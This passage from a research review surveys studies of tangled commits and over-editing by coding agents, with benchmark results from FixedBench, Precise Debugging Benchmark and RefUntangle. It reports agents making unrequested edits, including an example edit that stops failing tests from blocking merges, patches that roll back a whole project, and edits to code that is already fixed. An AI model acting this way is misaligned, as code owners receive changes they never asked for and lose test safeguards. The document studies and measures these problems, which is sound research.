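Herzig and Zeller then compared the partitions with the original changes and measured precision as the share of operations placed in the correct partition. Precision averaged about 80% for combinations of two changes, 66% for three and 58% for four. The figure for two is the most relevant to their projects, because 73% of the real tangled changes contained two tasks. However, even a random split into two would place about half of the operations correctly, because the scoring matches partitions to tasks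 in whichever way fits best.

They argued that no single distance is enough, so they used several signals. Two edits that use the same variable probably belong together, but two edits on neighbouring lines may also belong together even if they share no variable. They did not report how well each signal worked alone, so this argument explains their design but is not an experimental result.

An agent's patch would be harder to separate than these combinations. Herzig and Zeller gave their algorithm the number of partitions to produce, but nobody knows in advance how many tasks an agent has mixed together. In the invented example, a similar method for Python could use the call graph to group the renamed helper with the code that calls it. It would probably leave the input validation with the fix, because they are close together and use the same variables. It would miss the continuous-integration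 edit, which contains no function or call.

The order of edits is another possible signal, and an agent's log usually records it. Yamashita, Hayashi and Saeki (2020) describe *ChangeBeadsThreader*, a tool that groups a developer's small edits by when they happened and whether they are in the same class or method. In their example, the automatic step wrongly groups a new logging line with a correction to a function call because the developer made the two edits close together in time. They argue that perfect separation is hard because "task" is ambiguous, so the tool lets developers correct the groups by hand.

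Even separating the edits perfectly would not identify the unwanted ones. Herzig and Zeller, for example, consider it reasonable to rename a method while fixing a bug that its misleading name had caused. Other researchers have labelled each line by hand according to its purpose, but these labels also don't show whether the owner wanted the change.

### Required edits far away, unwanted edits nearby

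Locality is least reliable when a required change has to touch many files, or when an unwanted change lies entirely inside the function the agent was asked to fix. Both situations are common, and the two 40-line patches from the start of this section can illustrate them.

Suppose the patch spread over ten directories adds a required argument to a function. One file defines the function and the other nine call it, so every edit is necessary, yet the entropy is 3.32 bits, the highest possible for ten files. If the agent forgot one of the calling files, the entropy would fall to 3.17 bits and the patch would look slightly more local, but the program would fail wherever that file calls the function.

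Comparing the agent's files with those in the developer patch works better here. If the developer made the same change, file coverage and the reverse share are both 10/10, and coverage drops to 9/10 if the agent misses a file. But the developer might have given the new argument a default value so that existing calls kept working. The developer patch would then change only one file, and the agent's reverse share would be 1/10 for a fix that is valid but took more work.

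Suppose an agent's patch replaces all 20 lines of a function when the bug was in only one of them. The developer's patch has two changed lines and the agent's has 40, since each replaced line counts as one deletion and one addition. Both patches have zero entropy and touch one file in one directory, and file coverage and the reverse share are both 1/1. The agent's patch therefore scores perfectly on every measure of spread, even though 38 of its changed lines are unnecessary, which a line count would reveal.

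Goel and colleagues provide data on how often agents' edits resemble these two cases. They checked whether each of 14,591 blocks of changed code lay outside every function the developer had changed, and whether it was unneeded, meaning that the tests still passed without it. The counts below are calculated from their published totals and percentages.

| Location of the block | Blocks | Unneeded blocks | Share unneeded |
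|---|---|---|---|
| Outside every function the developer changed | 2,607 | about 1,600 | 62% |
| Elsewhere | 11,984 | about 2,100 | 18% |

Location therefore helps to predict whether the tests need a block. Blocks outside the functions that the developer changed were more than three times as likely to be unneeded as blocks inside them. A block's size predicted whether it was outside those functions no better than guessing. The tests did need about 1,000 of the outside blocks, which may include updated callers and valid alternative fixes. A reviewer who checked only the outside blocks would miss 57% of the unneeded ones, because most blocks were in functions that the developer had also changed.

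## Changes that serve another purpose

Size and location are indirect signs of an unwanted edit. A reviewer can also ask what each edit is for. A patch is tangled if its edits serve more than one purpose, as in the commits that Herzig and Zeller tried to separate by distance and other signals. Sorted by purpose, the invented example looks like this:

| Purpose | Agent's changed lines | Developer's changed lines |
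|---|---|---|
| Correct the page count | 2 | 2 |
| Test the correction | 8 | 8 |
| Reject bad input values | 10 | 0 |
| Rename a helper function | 20 | 0 |
| Stop failing tests from blocking merges | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 10 |

The fix makes up 5% of the agent's patch and 20% of the developer's. The developer's patch is also tangled by this definition because it contains a test as well as a fix, though few owners would object to the test. Whether 5% is unusually low depends on what share of the changes in an ordinary human bug-fix patch fix the bug.

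### Labelling human bug fixes line by line

For *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues recruited researchers and programmers to answer this question by hand for 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 open-source Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. The project histories end in early 2019, before coding agents existed, so the commits show what people do without them.

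For each commit, four people labeled every changed line as a bug fix, test, documentation, whitespace (a change to spacing only), refactoring, or unrelated improvement. A label counted if at least three of the four chose it. The table shows the results for the 289,904 changed lines. Production files are Java files other than tests and examples.

| Label | All changed lines | Lines in production files |
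|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Test | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No agreed label, but nobody chose "bug fix" | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| No agreed label, and at least one person chose "bug fix" | 8.9% | 14.3% |

Only a quarter of the changed lines fixed the bug, fewer than were in tests. In the median commit, the fix made up 25% of all changed lines and 75% of those in production files. The 75% is well above the 49.2% in the table because some commits contain very few fixing lines, which lowers the share calculated from totals more than the median.

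The paper gives two sets of estimates, both allowing for uncertainty, for the share of changed lines that fix the bug. The abstract gives 17 to 32% of all changed lines and 66 to 87% of those in production files. The results section gives 22 to 38% and 69 to 93%. In both sets, most of the lines changed in a human bug fix do something other than fix the bug, but these extra lines are largely tests and documentation.

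The developer's patch in the invented example is ordinary by this standard. The fix makes up 20% of the whole patch and all of its production code. In the agent's patch, the fix makes up 2 of the 32 lines in production files, or 6%, compared with the human median of 75%. The other 30 lines are input validation and renaming, so tests and documentation don't account for the gap.

Herbold and colleagues also checked whether larger commits were more tangled. They plotted the number of changed production lines against the share that fixed the bug and found only a very weak correlation, which they attributed to chance. A large human commit therefore contains more lines unrelated to the bug than a small one, but not a noticeably larger proportion. Line counts alone would be a poor way to identify commits where the fix is only a small part of the change.

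These results come only from bug-fixing commits in mature Java projects with well-organised development. Developers may mix purposes more or less often when they add features.

### Benign and problematic tangling

Herbold and colleagues point out that tangling is not bad in itself, since adding a test along with a fix is good practice. They call tangling benign if it does not harm research that uses the commits as data, and problematic if it adds noise that only manual checking can remove. For research on program repair, edits to tests, documentation and spacing are benign because simple rules can filter them out. Refactorings and unrelated improvements in production code are problematic because a filter can't reliably tell them from the repair.

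Between 12 and 35% of the bugs had a fix with tangling that was problematic for program repair. The range is wide because some lines had no agreed label. The lower figure treats all of these lines as part of the fix, and the higher one treats them all as unrelated improvements. The range overlaps with the 7 to 20% of bug fixes that Herzig and Zeller judged to be tangled, although the two studies used very different methods.

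A code owner would divide the changes differently. Deleting a check from a test file is harmless to the researcher, who discards test files, but the owner could lose protection against future bugs. A refactoring that spoils the researcher's data may suit the owner. The continuous-integration edit in the invented example doesn't improve anything, but of the six labels, it would probably have to get "unrelated improvement".

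### Lines that people could not agree on

According to the abstract, about 11% of lines caused active disagreement. In the detailed results, the labellers failed to agree on 8.9% of all lines and 14.3% of those in production files when judging whether each line belonged to the fix.

Some of this could be carelessness, so Herbold and colleagues estimated how often people make random mistakes. When three labellers agreed and the fourth did not, they treated the fourth label as a mistake, which gave an error rate of 9% per person in production files. If *p* is that rate, the chance that exactly two of four people mislabel a line is

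6*p*²(1 − *p*)² = 6 × 0.09² × 0.91² ≈ 0.04

Random mistakes would therefore leave about 4% of production lines without an agreed label. The actual share was more than three times that, so most disputes were real differences of opinion. In the most common kind, two people called a line part of the fix and two called it a refactoring. Even splits between part of the fix and an unrelated improvement were almost as common.

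Careful people can disagree about whether a changed line is part of a fix. In one recurring case, a program crashes when a value is missing, and the developer fixes it by placing an existing line inside a new condition. The diff marks the re-indented line as changed, and it could count as part of the fix or as a change to spacing. If the developer had written the check without re-indenting the line, it would not appear in the diff.

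Reviewers could also disagree about the input validation in the invented example. If a reviewer considers a negative page size part of the same fault as the wrong page count, 12 of the 32 production lines (38%) serve the fix. The share falls to 6% if the reviewer considers it a separate matter.

Disagreement between labellers limits any automatic measure of purpose, because a program cannot match human judgement on lines where people contradict each other. In production code, that is about one line in seven. The uncertain lines are also concentrated where they most affect a study of collateral change. Labellers agreed that 4.3% of production lines were refactorings or unrelated improvements, but the figure would be 22% if every line without an agreed label also belonged in those categories. Testing a program against one person's labels would hide this uncertainty, so a fair test needs several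 labellers and a range of results.

Existing tools for detecting refactorings also make errors. The labellers could see suggestions from RefactoringMiner, a program that compares the structure of Java code before and after a change and lists the refactorings it finds. Of the 23,682 lines it marked as refactoring, 21.6% were part of the bug fix according to at least three labellers. Sometimes the program had missed a side effect that changed what the code did. This was version 1.0, and later versions may be more accurate.

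### Refactorings in agents' patches

Tian and colleagues used RefactoringMiner 3.0 to compare agents with developers. They took the 128 Java issues in Multi-SWE-bench, an extension of SWE-bench to other programming languages, and confirmed that none was mainly a request for refactoring, so they counted every refactoring in a patch as tangled with the task.

The benchmark's public collection has patches for these issues from three agent programs (SWE-agent, OpenHands and Agentless), each combined with 12 language models. Of the 4,608 attempts, 441 produced an empty patch and 474 produced one that could not be applied to the code. Excluding two more left 3,691 patches. The models include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

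Agents included refactoring in their patches less often than developers did. RefactoringMiner found at least one refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the developers', with averages of 0.66 and 1.75 refactorings per patch. The agents' rates varied by model, from 11% for Doubao-1.5-pro to 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all below the developers' rate. SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own steps, produced 70% of all the agents' refactorings. OpenHands gives the model similar freedom but had the lowest rate of the three programs, so freedom alone does not explain SWE-agent's share.

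The agents' most common refactoring was naming part of a long expression (*Extract Variable*), while the developers' was moving code into its own method (*Extract Method*). Tian and colleagues also report that agents used more types of refactoring, 73 against 46. That comparison is unfair to the developers because they wrote 128 patches to the agents' 3,691, and a larger collection will usually contain more types. Only two of the 12 models exceeded 46 types on their own.

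Comparing each agent patch with the developer's patch for the same issue gives four groups:

| | Developer refactored | Developer did not refactor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refactored | 398 (10.78%) | 393 (10.65%) |
| Agent did not refactor | 942 (25.52%) | 1,958 (53.05%) |

Agents refactored in 30% of their patches for issues where the developer had also refactored, and in 17% where the developer had not. Some issues evidently lead to refactoring whoever works on them. The 393 patches in which only the agent refactored are the most likely to contain collateral change. They make up about half of the agents' patches that included refactoring, but only a tenth of all their patches.

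Even those 393 are an uncertain guide to collateral change, because RefactoringMiner identifies the form of an edit, not its purpose. For example, it lists adding a parameter to a method as a refactoring, although a fix may need the new parameter. It also doesn't detect extra changes that leave the structure of existing code alone. In a Java version of the invented example, it could detect the renaming but not the input validation or the edit to the continuous-integration file. The agents' lower rate of refactoring therefore doesn't rule out a higher rate of other unrequested changes.

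### Two patches that rolled back a whole project

OpenHands wrote the other two excluded patches with Gemini 2.5 Pro, both for jackson-databind, a Java library that converts data to and from JSON. Each patch returned the whole project to an older version instead of making a limited repair. One changed 476 files and the other changed 111.

RefactoringMiner counted the two rollbacks as 1,122 refactorings, including 653 removals of the marker that identifies a Java method as a test. Tian and colleagues excluded both patches to avoid distorting the results. This is reasonable in a study of refactoring, since the two patches would have raised the agents' average from 0.66 to 0.96 refactorings per patch.

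These two patches may be the most important in the collection for a study of collateral change, because someone who reports a single bug does not expect to lose every improvement made since an earlier release. A simple rule that flags any patch touching more than 80 files would have caught both, as well as the 16,881-line pull request. Rare accidents on this scale have little effect on the share of patches with refactorings, so readers can learn almost nothing from that percentage about how often they happen.

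### Refactorings and code that does not compile

A Java program must compile before it can run, and the compiler rejects inconsistent code. Tian and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how factors relate to a yes-or-no outcome, to test whether patches with refactorings were less likely to compile or to pass the benchmark's tests. They accounted for the issue's difficulty, type and length, the model and agent program, the number of changed lines and files, and the overlap with the developer's patch.

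Patches with a refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling (odds ratio 0.42). If a patch without a refactoring had a 50% chance of compiling, a similar patch with one would have about a 30% chance. The regression already accounts for changed lines and files, so knowing a patch's purpose seems to help predict whether it compiles even when its size is known.

Refactoring had no significant association with passing the tests (an odds ratio of 1.09). Code that does not compile cannot pass, but this result is compatible with the one on compilation if refactorings mostly break patches that would have failed the tests anyway. The overall odds ratio may also combine opposite associations for different kinds of refactoring. The odds of passing were 78% lower for patches with refactorings of whole methods, but more than four times as high for patches with refactorings that remove something, such as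 a parameter. The second figure is based on only 114 patches.

One task was to let a jackson-databind class update an existing object when reading data. The successful patches added a new three-parameter version of a method and kept the two-parameter version. One agent instead added the third parameter to the existing method. Java requires the class to have the two-parameter version, so the code no longer compiled. Of the 34 patches agents wrote for this task, 22 passed all the tests, and the three that refactored whole methods all failed to compile.

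The regression does not prove that refactoring caused the failures, because an incorrect analysis of the code may lead a model both to restructure it needlessly and to get the fix wrong. The 3,691 patches address only 128 issues, and the regression has no separate term for each issue, so the results are probably less certain than they appear. The tests are also imperfect, since 17 of the 128 developer patches fail them.

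### Removing or repairing the refactorings

Tian and colleagues then built RefUntangle, a tool that revises an agent's patch after the agent has finished. It works in four steps:

1. RefactoringMiner lists the refactorings in the patch.
2. A language model judges whether each one is necessary for resolving the issue, and whether it is safe, meaning that it does not break other code or cause inconsistencies.
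3. The tool keeps refactorings that are necessary and safe, marks necessary but unsafe ones for repair, and marks unnecessary ones for removal even if they are safe.
4. The model writes a new patch that follows these decisions.

In the invented example, the model would probably classify the renaming as unnecessary, and removing it would cut the patch from 42 lines to 22.

Tian and colleagues ran the tool with two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model both judged the refactorings and rewrote the patches.

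| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with refactorings that the model judged | 787 | 791 |
| Patches with an unnecessary or unsafe refactoring | 561 (71.28%) | 399 (50.44%) |
| The same patches as a share of all 3,691 | 15% | 11% |
| Patches that the model revised | 476 | 370 |
| Revised patches that compiled before | 94 (19.75%) | 70 (18.92%) |
| Revised patches that compiled afterwards | 141 (29.62%) | 174 (47.03%) |
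| Revised patches that newly passed all tests | 6 (1.26%) | 16 (4.32%) |

Of the agent-generated patches that contain a refactoring, 50.44 to 71.28% have one that is unnecessary or unsafe. The paper describes this range as the share of agent-generated patches, but the share among all the agents' patches is about 11 to 15%. That share includes patches whose only fault was a necessary refactoring done badly, which is a defect in the fix and not collateral change.

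The judgements are also uncertain. The two models' counts of patches needing revision differed by 162, and Tian and colleagues did not check the models' decisions against human judgements on a large scale. The models also had instructions to favour a minimal change, which may have made them more likely to call a refactoring unnecessary. A single human judge would not resolve the uncertainty either, because Herbold and colleagues' labellers often disagreed about refactorings.

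The abstract reports that the compilation rate improved from 19.34% to 38.33%, averaged across the two models. These rates cover only patches that the model had flagged and that had not resolved their issue, so 19.34% is not the compilation rate for all agents' patches, or even for all those with refactorings.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 110 patches in that group went from failing to compile to compiling, while six that had compiled no longer did. Tian and colleagues do not report results for asking the same model to correct the patch without mentioning refactorings, so part of the gain may come from giving a failed patch a second attempt, sometimes with a stronger model than the one that wrote it.

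A repair to Gson, another Java library for JSON, suggests that RefUntangle sometimes corrects accidents. SWE-agent with GPT-4o had written a sound fix but had also pasted an unrelated test class over the beginning of a source file. RefactoringMiner reported the damage as a moved class. RefUntangle removed the pasted code, and the patch then passed every test. But the agent had also added a required parameter to a constructor, the code that creates an object of a class. The developers had kept the old constructor alongside the new one so that existing calls would still work. The revised patch did not restore the old constructor, and no test detected the omission.

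Tian and colleagues did not use RefUntangle to revise flagged patches that already resolved their issue, which are the patches a code owner is most likely to merge. It is therefore unknown whether the tool can remove needless refactorings from a working patch without breaking the fix.

### Splitting a patch into separate commits

Another option is to keep all the edits but put each purpose in its own commit, so that the owner can accept the fix and reject the renaming. Lin, Zhou and Li (2026), in *AtomicCommitBench*, gave agents 800 real changes that developers had made as several commits. The best agent's grouping scored 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the developers' grouping. A simpler, text-based method scored much higher on artificial combinations of commits than on these real changes, so Herzig and Zeller's tests on artificial combinations may also have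 been too easy. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, split 131 agent-written patches so that the code still ran after every commit. In a separate test, other agents could repair a larger share of faulty patches when they had such histories, an increase of about five percentage points.

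## Distance from a minimal patch known in advance

Nobody knows the smallest adequate fix for most real bugs, so labelling edits by purpose does not show how much change a task needed. Researchers can instead build tasks whose minimal patch they know. They can break a working function in one or two places, so that undoing the damage is the minimal patch, or give an agent an issue that developers have already fixed, so that the minimal patch is empty.

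### Breaking a working function

Zhu and colleagues took 400 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench, whose tasks each come with a correct solution and tests. They put one fault into 232 of the solutions and two into the other 168. The faults are small and mechanical, such as replacing < with <=, shifting a loop's range by one, reversing a sort or changing a constant. They kept a faulty solution only if it failed the original tests.

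The functions average 10.4 lines, and the longest has 34. About half of the minimal patches change a single token (a unit of code such as a name, operator or bracket), and none affects more than two lines.

The model receives a description of the task and the faulty function, followed by the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." It then writes out the whole function again. The word "complete" could lead the model to add code to a function that needs only the correction.

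Undoing the damage is known to repair the code, but a smaller repair sometimes exists. In a separate experiment with small models that Zhu and colleagues had trained, 8.5% of the correct repairs changed fewer tokens than undoing the damage, the supposed minimum. The differences are small because undoing the damage changes only a token or two in most tasks.

### Excess edit distance

The token edit distance between two versions of a function is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Zhu and colleagues ignore comments and formatting, and divide this number by the length of the longer version:

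d(X, Y) = edits that turn X into Y ÷ tokens in the longer of X and Y

If C is the faulty code, G the correct code and M the model's output, the excess distance is

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose the faulty page-count function from the invented example has 50 tokens, and the minimal patch replaces one of them. Then d(G, C) = 1/50 = 0.02. A model makes the same correction but also inserts 30 tokens of input validation, so its output has 80 tokens and differs from the faulty code by 31 edits. Then d(M, C) = 31/80 = 0.3875, and the excess is 0.3675.

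An excess of zero means that the model changed about as much as the minimal patch did. A different but valid fix of the same size also scores zero. A longer fix scores higher, even if every token in it is necessary.

The score also depends on the function's length. If the page-count function had 500 tokens instead of 50, the same 31 edits would give an excess of only 0.056. This makes it hard to compare excess distances between a short function and a long file.

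Other ways of measuring the size of an edit give similar results. Across 1,123 correct repairs, the number of changed lines and the number of changes to the program's parsed structure each had a rank correlation of about 0.91 with excess distance. Zhu and colleagues decided against CodeBLEU, a common measure of similarity between programs, because it sometimes rated a rewritten statement as a smaller change than a renamed variable.

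*Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier measure, ExcessCode, which is the share of changed lines that the tests never run. It doesn't count needless lines that the tests do run, such as a needless check at the top of a function.

### Passing tests and editing little

In one BigCodeBench function, a loop boundary was off by one, and changing a single line fixed it. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code to validate input, convert data types, handle missing values and resample a curve. Both versions passed all five tests.

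Zhu and colleagues gave the same buggy function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five answers all passed, the median patch ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines, so fixing the bug did not require a long patch. Newer models did not consistently write smaller patches than the ones they replaced. These results cover a single bug, which Zhu and colleagues chose as an illustration.

The full benchmark covers 50 settings, each a model with extended reasoning either on or off. The average excess distance, counting only repairs that passed the tests, was 0.195. In a function of average length (about 110 tokens), that is equivalent to replacing about 23 tokens or inserting about 30, whereas the minimal patch usually changes one or two. The table gives a selection of these results.

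| Model | Functions repaired | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 0.115 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 |
| Mistral Medium | 80.2% | 0.132 |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 80.2% | 0.235 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning | 71.3% | 0.438 |

GPT-5.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek Chat V3.1 repaired almost the same share of the functions, but GPT-5.5's excess was more than twice Mistral Medium's. A benchmark that reported only that share would not show this difference.

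Settings that repaired more functions still tended to make fewer unnecessary changes. All 17 settings that repaired at least 85% of the functions had an average excess below 0.15. The nine settings with an excess above 0.29, eight of them with OpenAI models, repaired between 71 and 82%. Rewriting may itself cause failures, since each rewritten line could introduce an error. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible slightly raised the share of functions they repaired, which fits that explanation.

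More computation did not reliably reduce the excess. Extended reasoning lowered it for some models and raised it for others. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

### What triggers rewriting, and what models add

Some faults led to more rewriting than others. Zhu and colleagues compared the faults using five models and a larger set of 2,000 damaged functions, made from the same 400 tasks.

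| Fault | Functions repaired | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary when taking part of a list | 87.4% | 0.353 |
| Wrong position in a list | 78.0% | 0.244 |
| Reversed sort order | 70.9% | 0.239 |
| Wrong comparison, such as < for <= | 79.9% | 0.210 |
| Inverted condition | 77.8% | 0.207 |
| Wrong check for a special case | 79.1% | 0.205 |

The fault with the highest repair rate in this table also had the largest excess, so difficulty alone does not explain the rewriting. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a wrong list boundary as a sign that the function lacks safety checks, and then add them. But that fault appears in only three of the original 400 tasks, so its figure may reflect only a few functions.

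Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label what the models added in each of the 530 passing repairs whose excess was at least 0.5. A repair could have more than one label.

| Kind of rewriting | Share of the 530 repairs |
|---|---|
| Broad validation, checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| A new solution in place of a local correction | 63.2% |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| New features, such as more elaborate plots | 23.6% |
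| Backup resources or hardcoded data | 3.2% |

Changed outputs and side effects are the most likely to be collateral change, because other code may depend on the old behaviour. For example, one function wrote each measurement of processor use to a file on its own line. GPT-5.5 fixed a bug in the function but also made it collect the measurements and write them as a single list. The tests passed, but a program that read the file line by line would stop working.

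GPT-5.5 later labelled all 8,195 passing repairs in the larger set. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Excess distance | Passing repairs | Share with changed outputs or side effects | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 2,644 | 1.6% | about 40 |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 1,432 | 17.9% | about 260 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 2,083 | 29.3% | about 610 |
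| Above 0.3, below 0.5 | 1,506 | 32.9% | about 500 |
| 0.5 or more | 530 | 36.4% | about 190 |

Repairs at or below the minimum size were almost never labeled as changing outputs or side effects, and the share with this label rose with the excess over the minimum. But the largest rewrites contained only about 12% of the labeled repairs, so a reviewer who looked only at those rewrites would miss the rest. The share rose mostly at the low end of the scale, so the difference between no excess and a little excess is more informative than the difference between a large rewrite and a very large one.

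The labels for changed outputs and side effects are also the least reliable. When five language models labelled the same 500 repairs, agreement between their labels was lower for this category than for any other kind of rewriting, at 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Agreement with human judgement

Zhu and colleagues asked three people with five to ten years of software development experience to compare 100 pairs of repairs and choose which repair in each pair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same function and passed its tests, and the judges did not know which models had written them.

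In pairs with a clear majority, the majority chose the repair with the smaller excess distance 94.8% of the time for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. A second automatic measure, based on how many branches and nested blocks a repair adds, matched the majority's choice 72.7% of the time for ease of review and 69.2% for faithfulness.

High agreement on faithfulness is unsurprising, because a repair that changes fewer tokens will usually look closer to the original. The result for ease of review is more useful, since a longer repair could have been clearer. The judges were not asked whether they would want the extra code, and they did not own the functions, so the results support excess distance more as a measure of over-editing than of collateral change.

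One person also examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess, without knowing which model had written each one. The reviewer found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes, and could not classify 4. Unnecessary edits therefore appeared in 82.3% of the 96 classified repairs (95% confidence interval 73.5 to 88.6%). About one in six of those repairs was a valid alternative fix, so a high excess over a known minimal patch does not always mean unnecessary edits.

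### Crediting valid alternatives

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also injects bugs into working code, but its scoring partly allows for valid alternatives. Its recall score is the share of injected bugs that the model fixed, and its precision score is the share of the model's edited lines that were needed for the fixes. If a bug needs a one-line correction and the model edits ten lines, including that one, precision is 10%.

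Suppose the known correction for a bug changes one line, but a model fixes the bug in a different way that takes three. The scoring program tests subsets of the model's edits to find the smallest one that still fixes the bug, then credits every line in that subset, up to two more than the known correction. All three lines would count as needed, but a fix that took eight lines would receive credit for only three.

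When a bug spans several lines, correcting only some of them may be enough to pass the tests. The known correction would then be larger than the true minimum. The benchmark therefore discards any of its short multi-line bugs that a partial correction can fix.

The benchmark's main set has 5,751 examples, each with one to four single-line bugs. All nine models were prompted to make minimal edits, but none averaged above 72% precision.

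| Model | Programs that passed the tests | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 79.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% |

These figures probably understate the models' precision on ordinary injected bugs, because the benchmark dropped the 1,838 of its original 7,589 examples that at least seven of the nine models handled perfectly. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute figures. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning passed the tests most often in this table, while Qwen3-Coder passed least often but was far more precise.

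### Short functions and artificial faults

Both benchmarks differ from most repository work, which rarely consists of correcting one token in a ten-line function. In the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, the model must write out the whole function, so changing a line takes little more effort than copying it. Coding agents usually edit only parts of a file, which may lead them to make fewer unnecessary changes. The rest of the function in the benchmarks is also known to be correct, whereas a developer who finds one bug in real code may have reason to check for others nearby.

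Real repository tasks give some support to this objection. Goel and colleagues found that 11% of the blocks of code in an average agent patch on SWE-bench Verified were not needed to pass the tests. That figure isn't directly comparable with excess distance, but it doesn't suggest wholesale rewriting.

Other evidence suggests that over-editing is not limited to short functions. Claude Code, a coding agent that could run the tests and see the errors, still had a precision of only about 50% on *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. The benchmark also has 228 examples with bugs in files of 110 to 1,222 lines, though these come from only 32 files in six repositories. Models that passed more tests were still not always more precise, and this was also true of newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

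The faults' artificial origin may matter less than their size. Zhu and colleagues also tested small models on real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java projects, using only bugs that developers had fixed within a single method. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an average excess of 0.105 on these bugs, close to the 0.123 for a Qwen3 model of the same size on the injected Python faults. But it repaired only 15% of the Java bugs, and the ones it repaired may have been unusually simple.

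Injected faults of this kind also limit what a study can find. Zhu and colleagues' measure covers one function, so it could detect the input validation in the invented example, but not the renaming in other files or the edit that stops failing tests from blocking merges.

### Issues that are already fixed

Software projects often receive reports of problems that no longer exist. A developer may have fixed the same fault in response to another report, or the user may be running an old version. Gloaguen and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates can account for up to 49% of a project's bug reports. An agent that receives such a report should find that the problem is gone and leave the code alone.

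FixedBench, a benchmark by Gloaguen and colleagues, gives agents 200 tasks that have already been fixed, so no edits are needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, each run in its own company's agent program, made unneeded edits in 35 to 65% of cases.

The agents worked under favourable conditions, since the fix was the most recent commit in the repository's history and they could run the project's tests immediately. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the history and left the agents to install the necessary software, the share of tasks in which the agent left the code alone fell from 65.0 to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5 to 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Adding a test that already passed, showing that the bug was gone, raised the shares only to 72.7 and 70.0%, respectively.

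Memorisation is less of a problem here than for other results from SWE-bench Verified, because the developer patch is already in the code. A model that has memorised the patch gains nothing by submitting it.

An earlier version of the study from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab used 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 135 tasks from less well-known repositories. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 24% of these tasks, compared with 60.5% in the later version. The two versions used different tasks, which may explain much of the gap. The finding that agents often edit correct code therefore seems more reliable than any particular rate.

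### Four prompts

Gloaguen and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue text only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the problem first, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the problem first, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

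Asking the agents to reproduce the problem did not help by itself, and it made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The improvement came from telling them they could finish the task without making a change. None of the four versions clearly reduced the share of ordinary SWE-bench Verified issues that the agents resolved.

Permission mattered more than checking, apparently because Sonnet 4.6 noticed the fix about equally often with or without permission to leave the code alone. Its logs stated that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of runs with the third set of instructions and 81.0% with the fourth, but it was much more likely to leave the code alone when the instructions described that as an acceptable result. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning time from the lowest to the highest setting had little effect, increasing its share from 61.5 to 65.8%.

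Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias and suggest it comes from training dominated by tasks that require a change. They did not test that explanation by training a model differently. The prompts show only that agents leave code alone more often when told they may.

### Partly fixed code

An agent can also fail to change code that needs changing. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, to write patches that did not resolve their issues. They applied these patches in 150 tasks and gave the agents the original issues, so the agents had to notice that the existing fix was wrong and correct it.

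| State of the code | Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 left it alone | GPT-5.4 mini left it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly fixed | The issue text only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Wrongly fixed | The issue text only | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Correctly fixed | Fix it or change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |
| Wrongly fixed | Fix it or change nothing | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Both models left the wrongly fixed code alone at least as often as the correctly fixed code, whichever instructions they had. An agent that could tell a good fix from a bad one would leave the correctly fixed code alone much more often. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 nano had failed the wrongly fixed tasks, which may be harder than the rest. Even so, the better instructions seem to have made the agents less willing to edit without making them better at judging when an edit was necessary.

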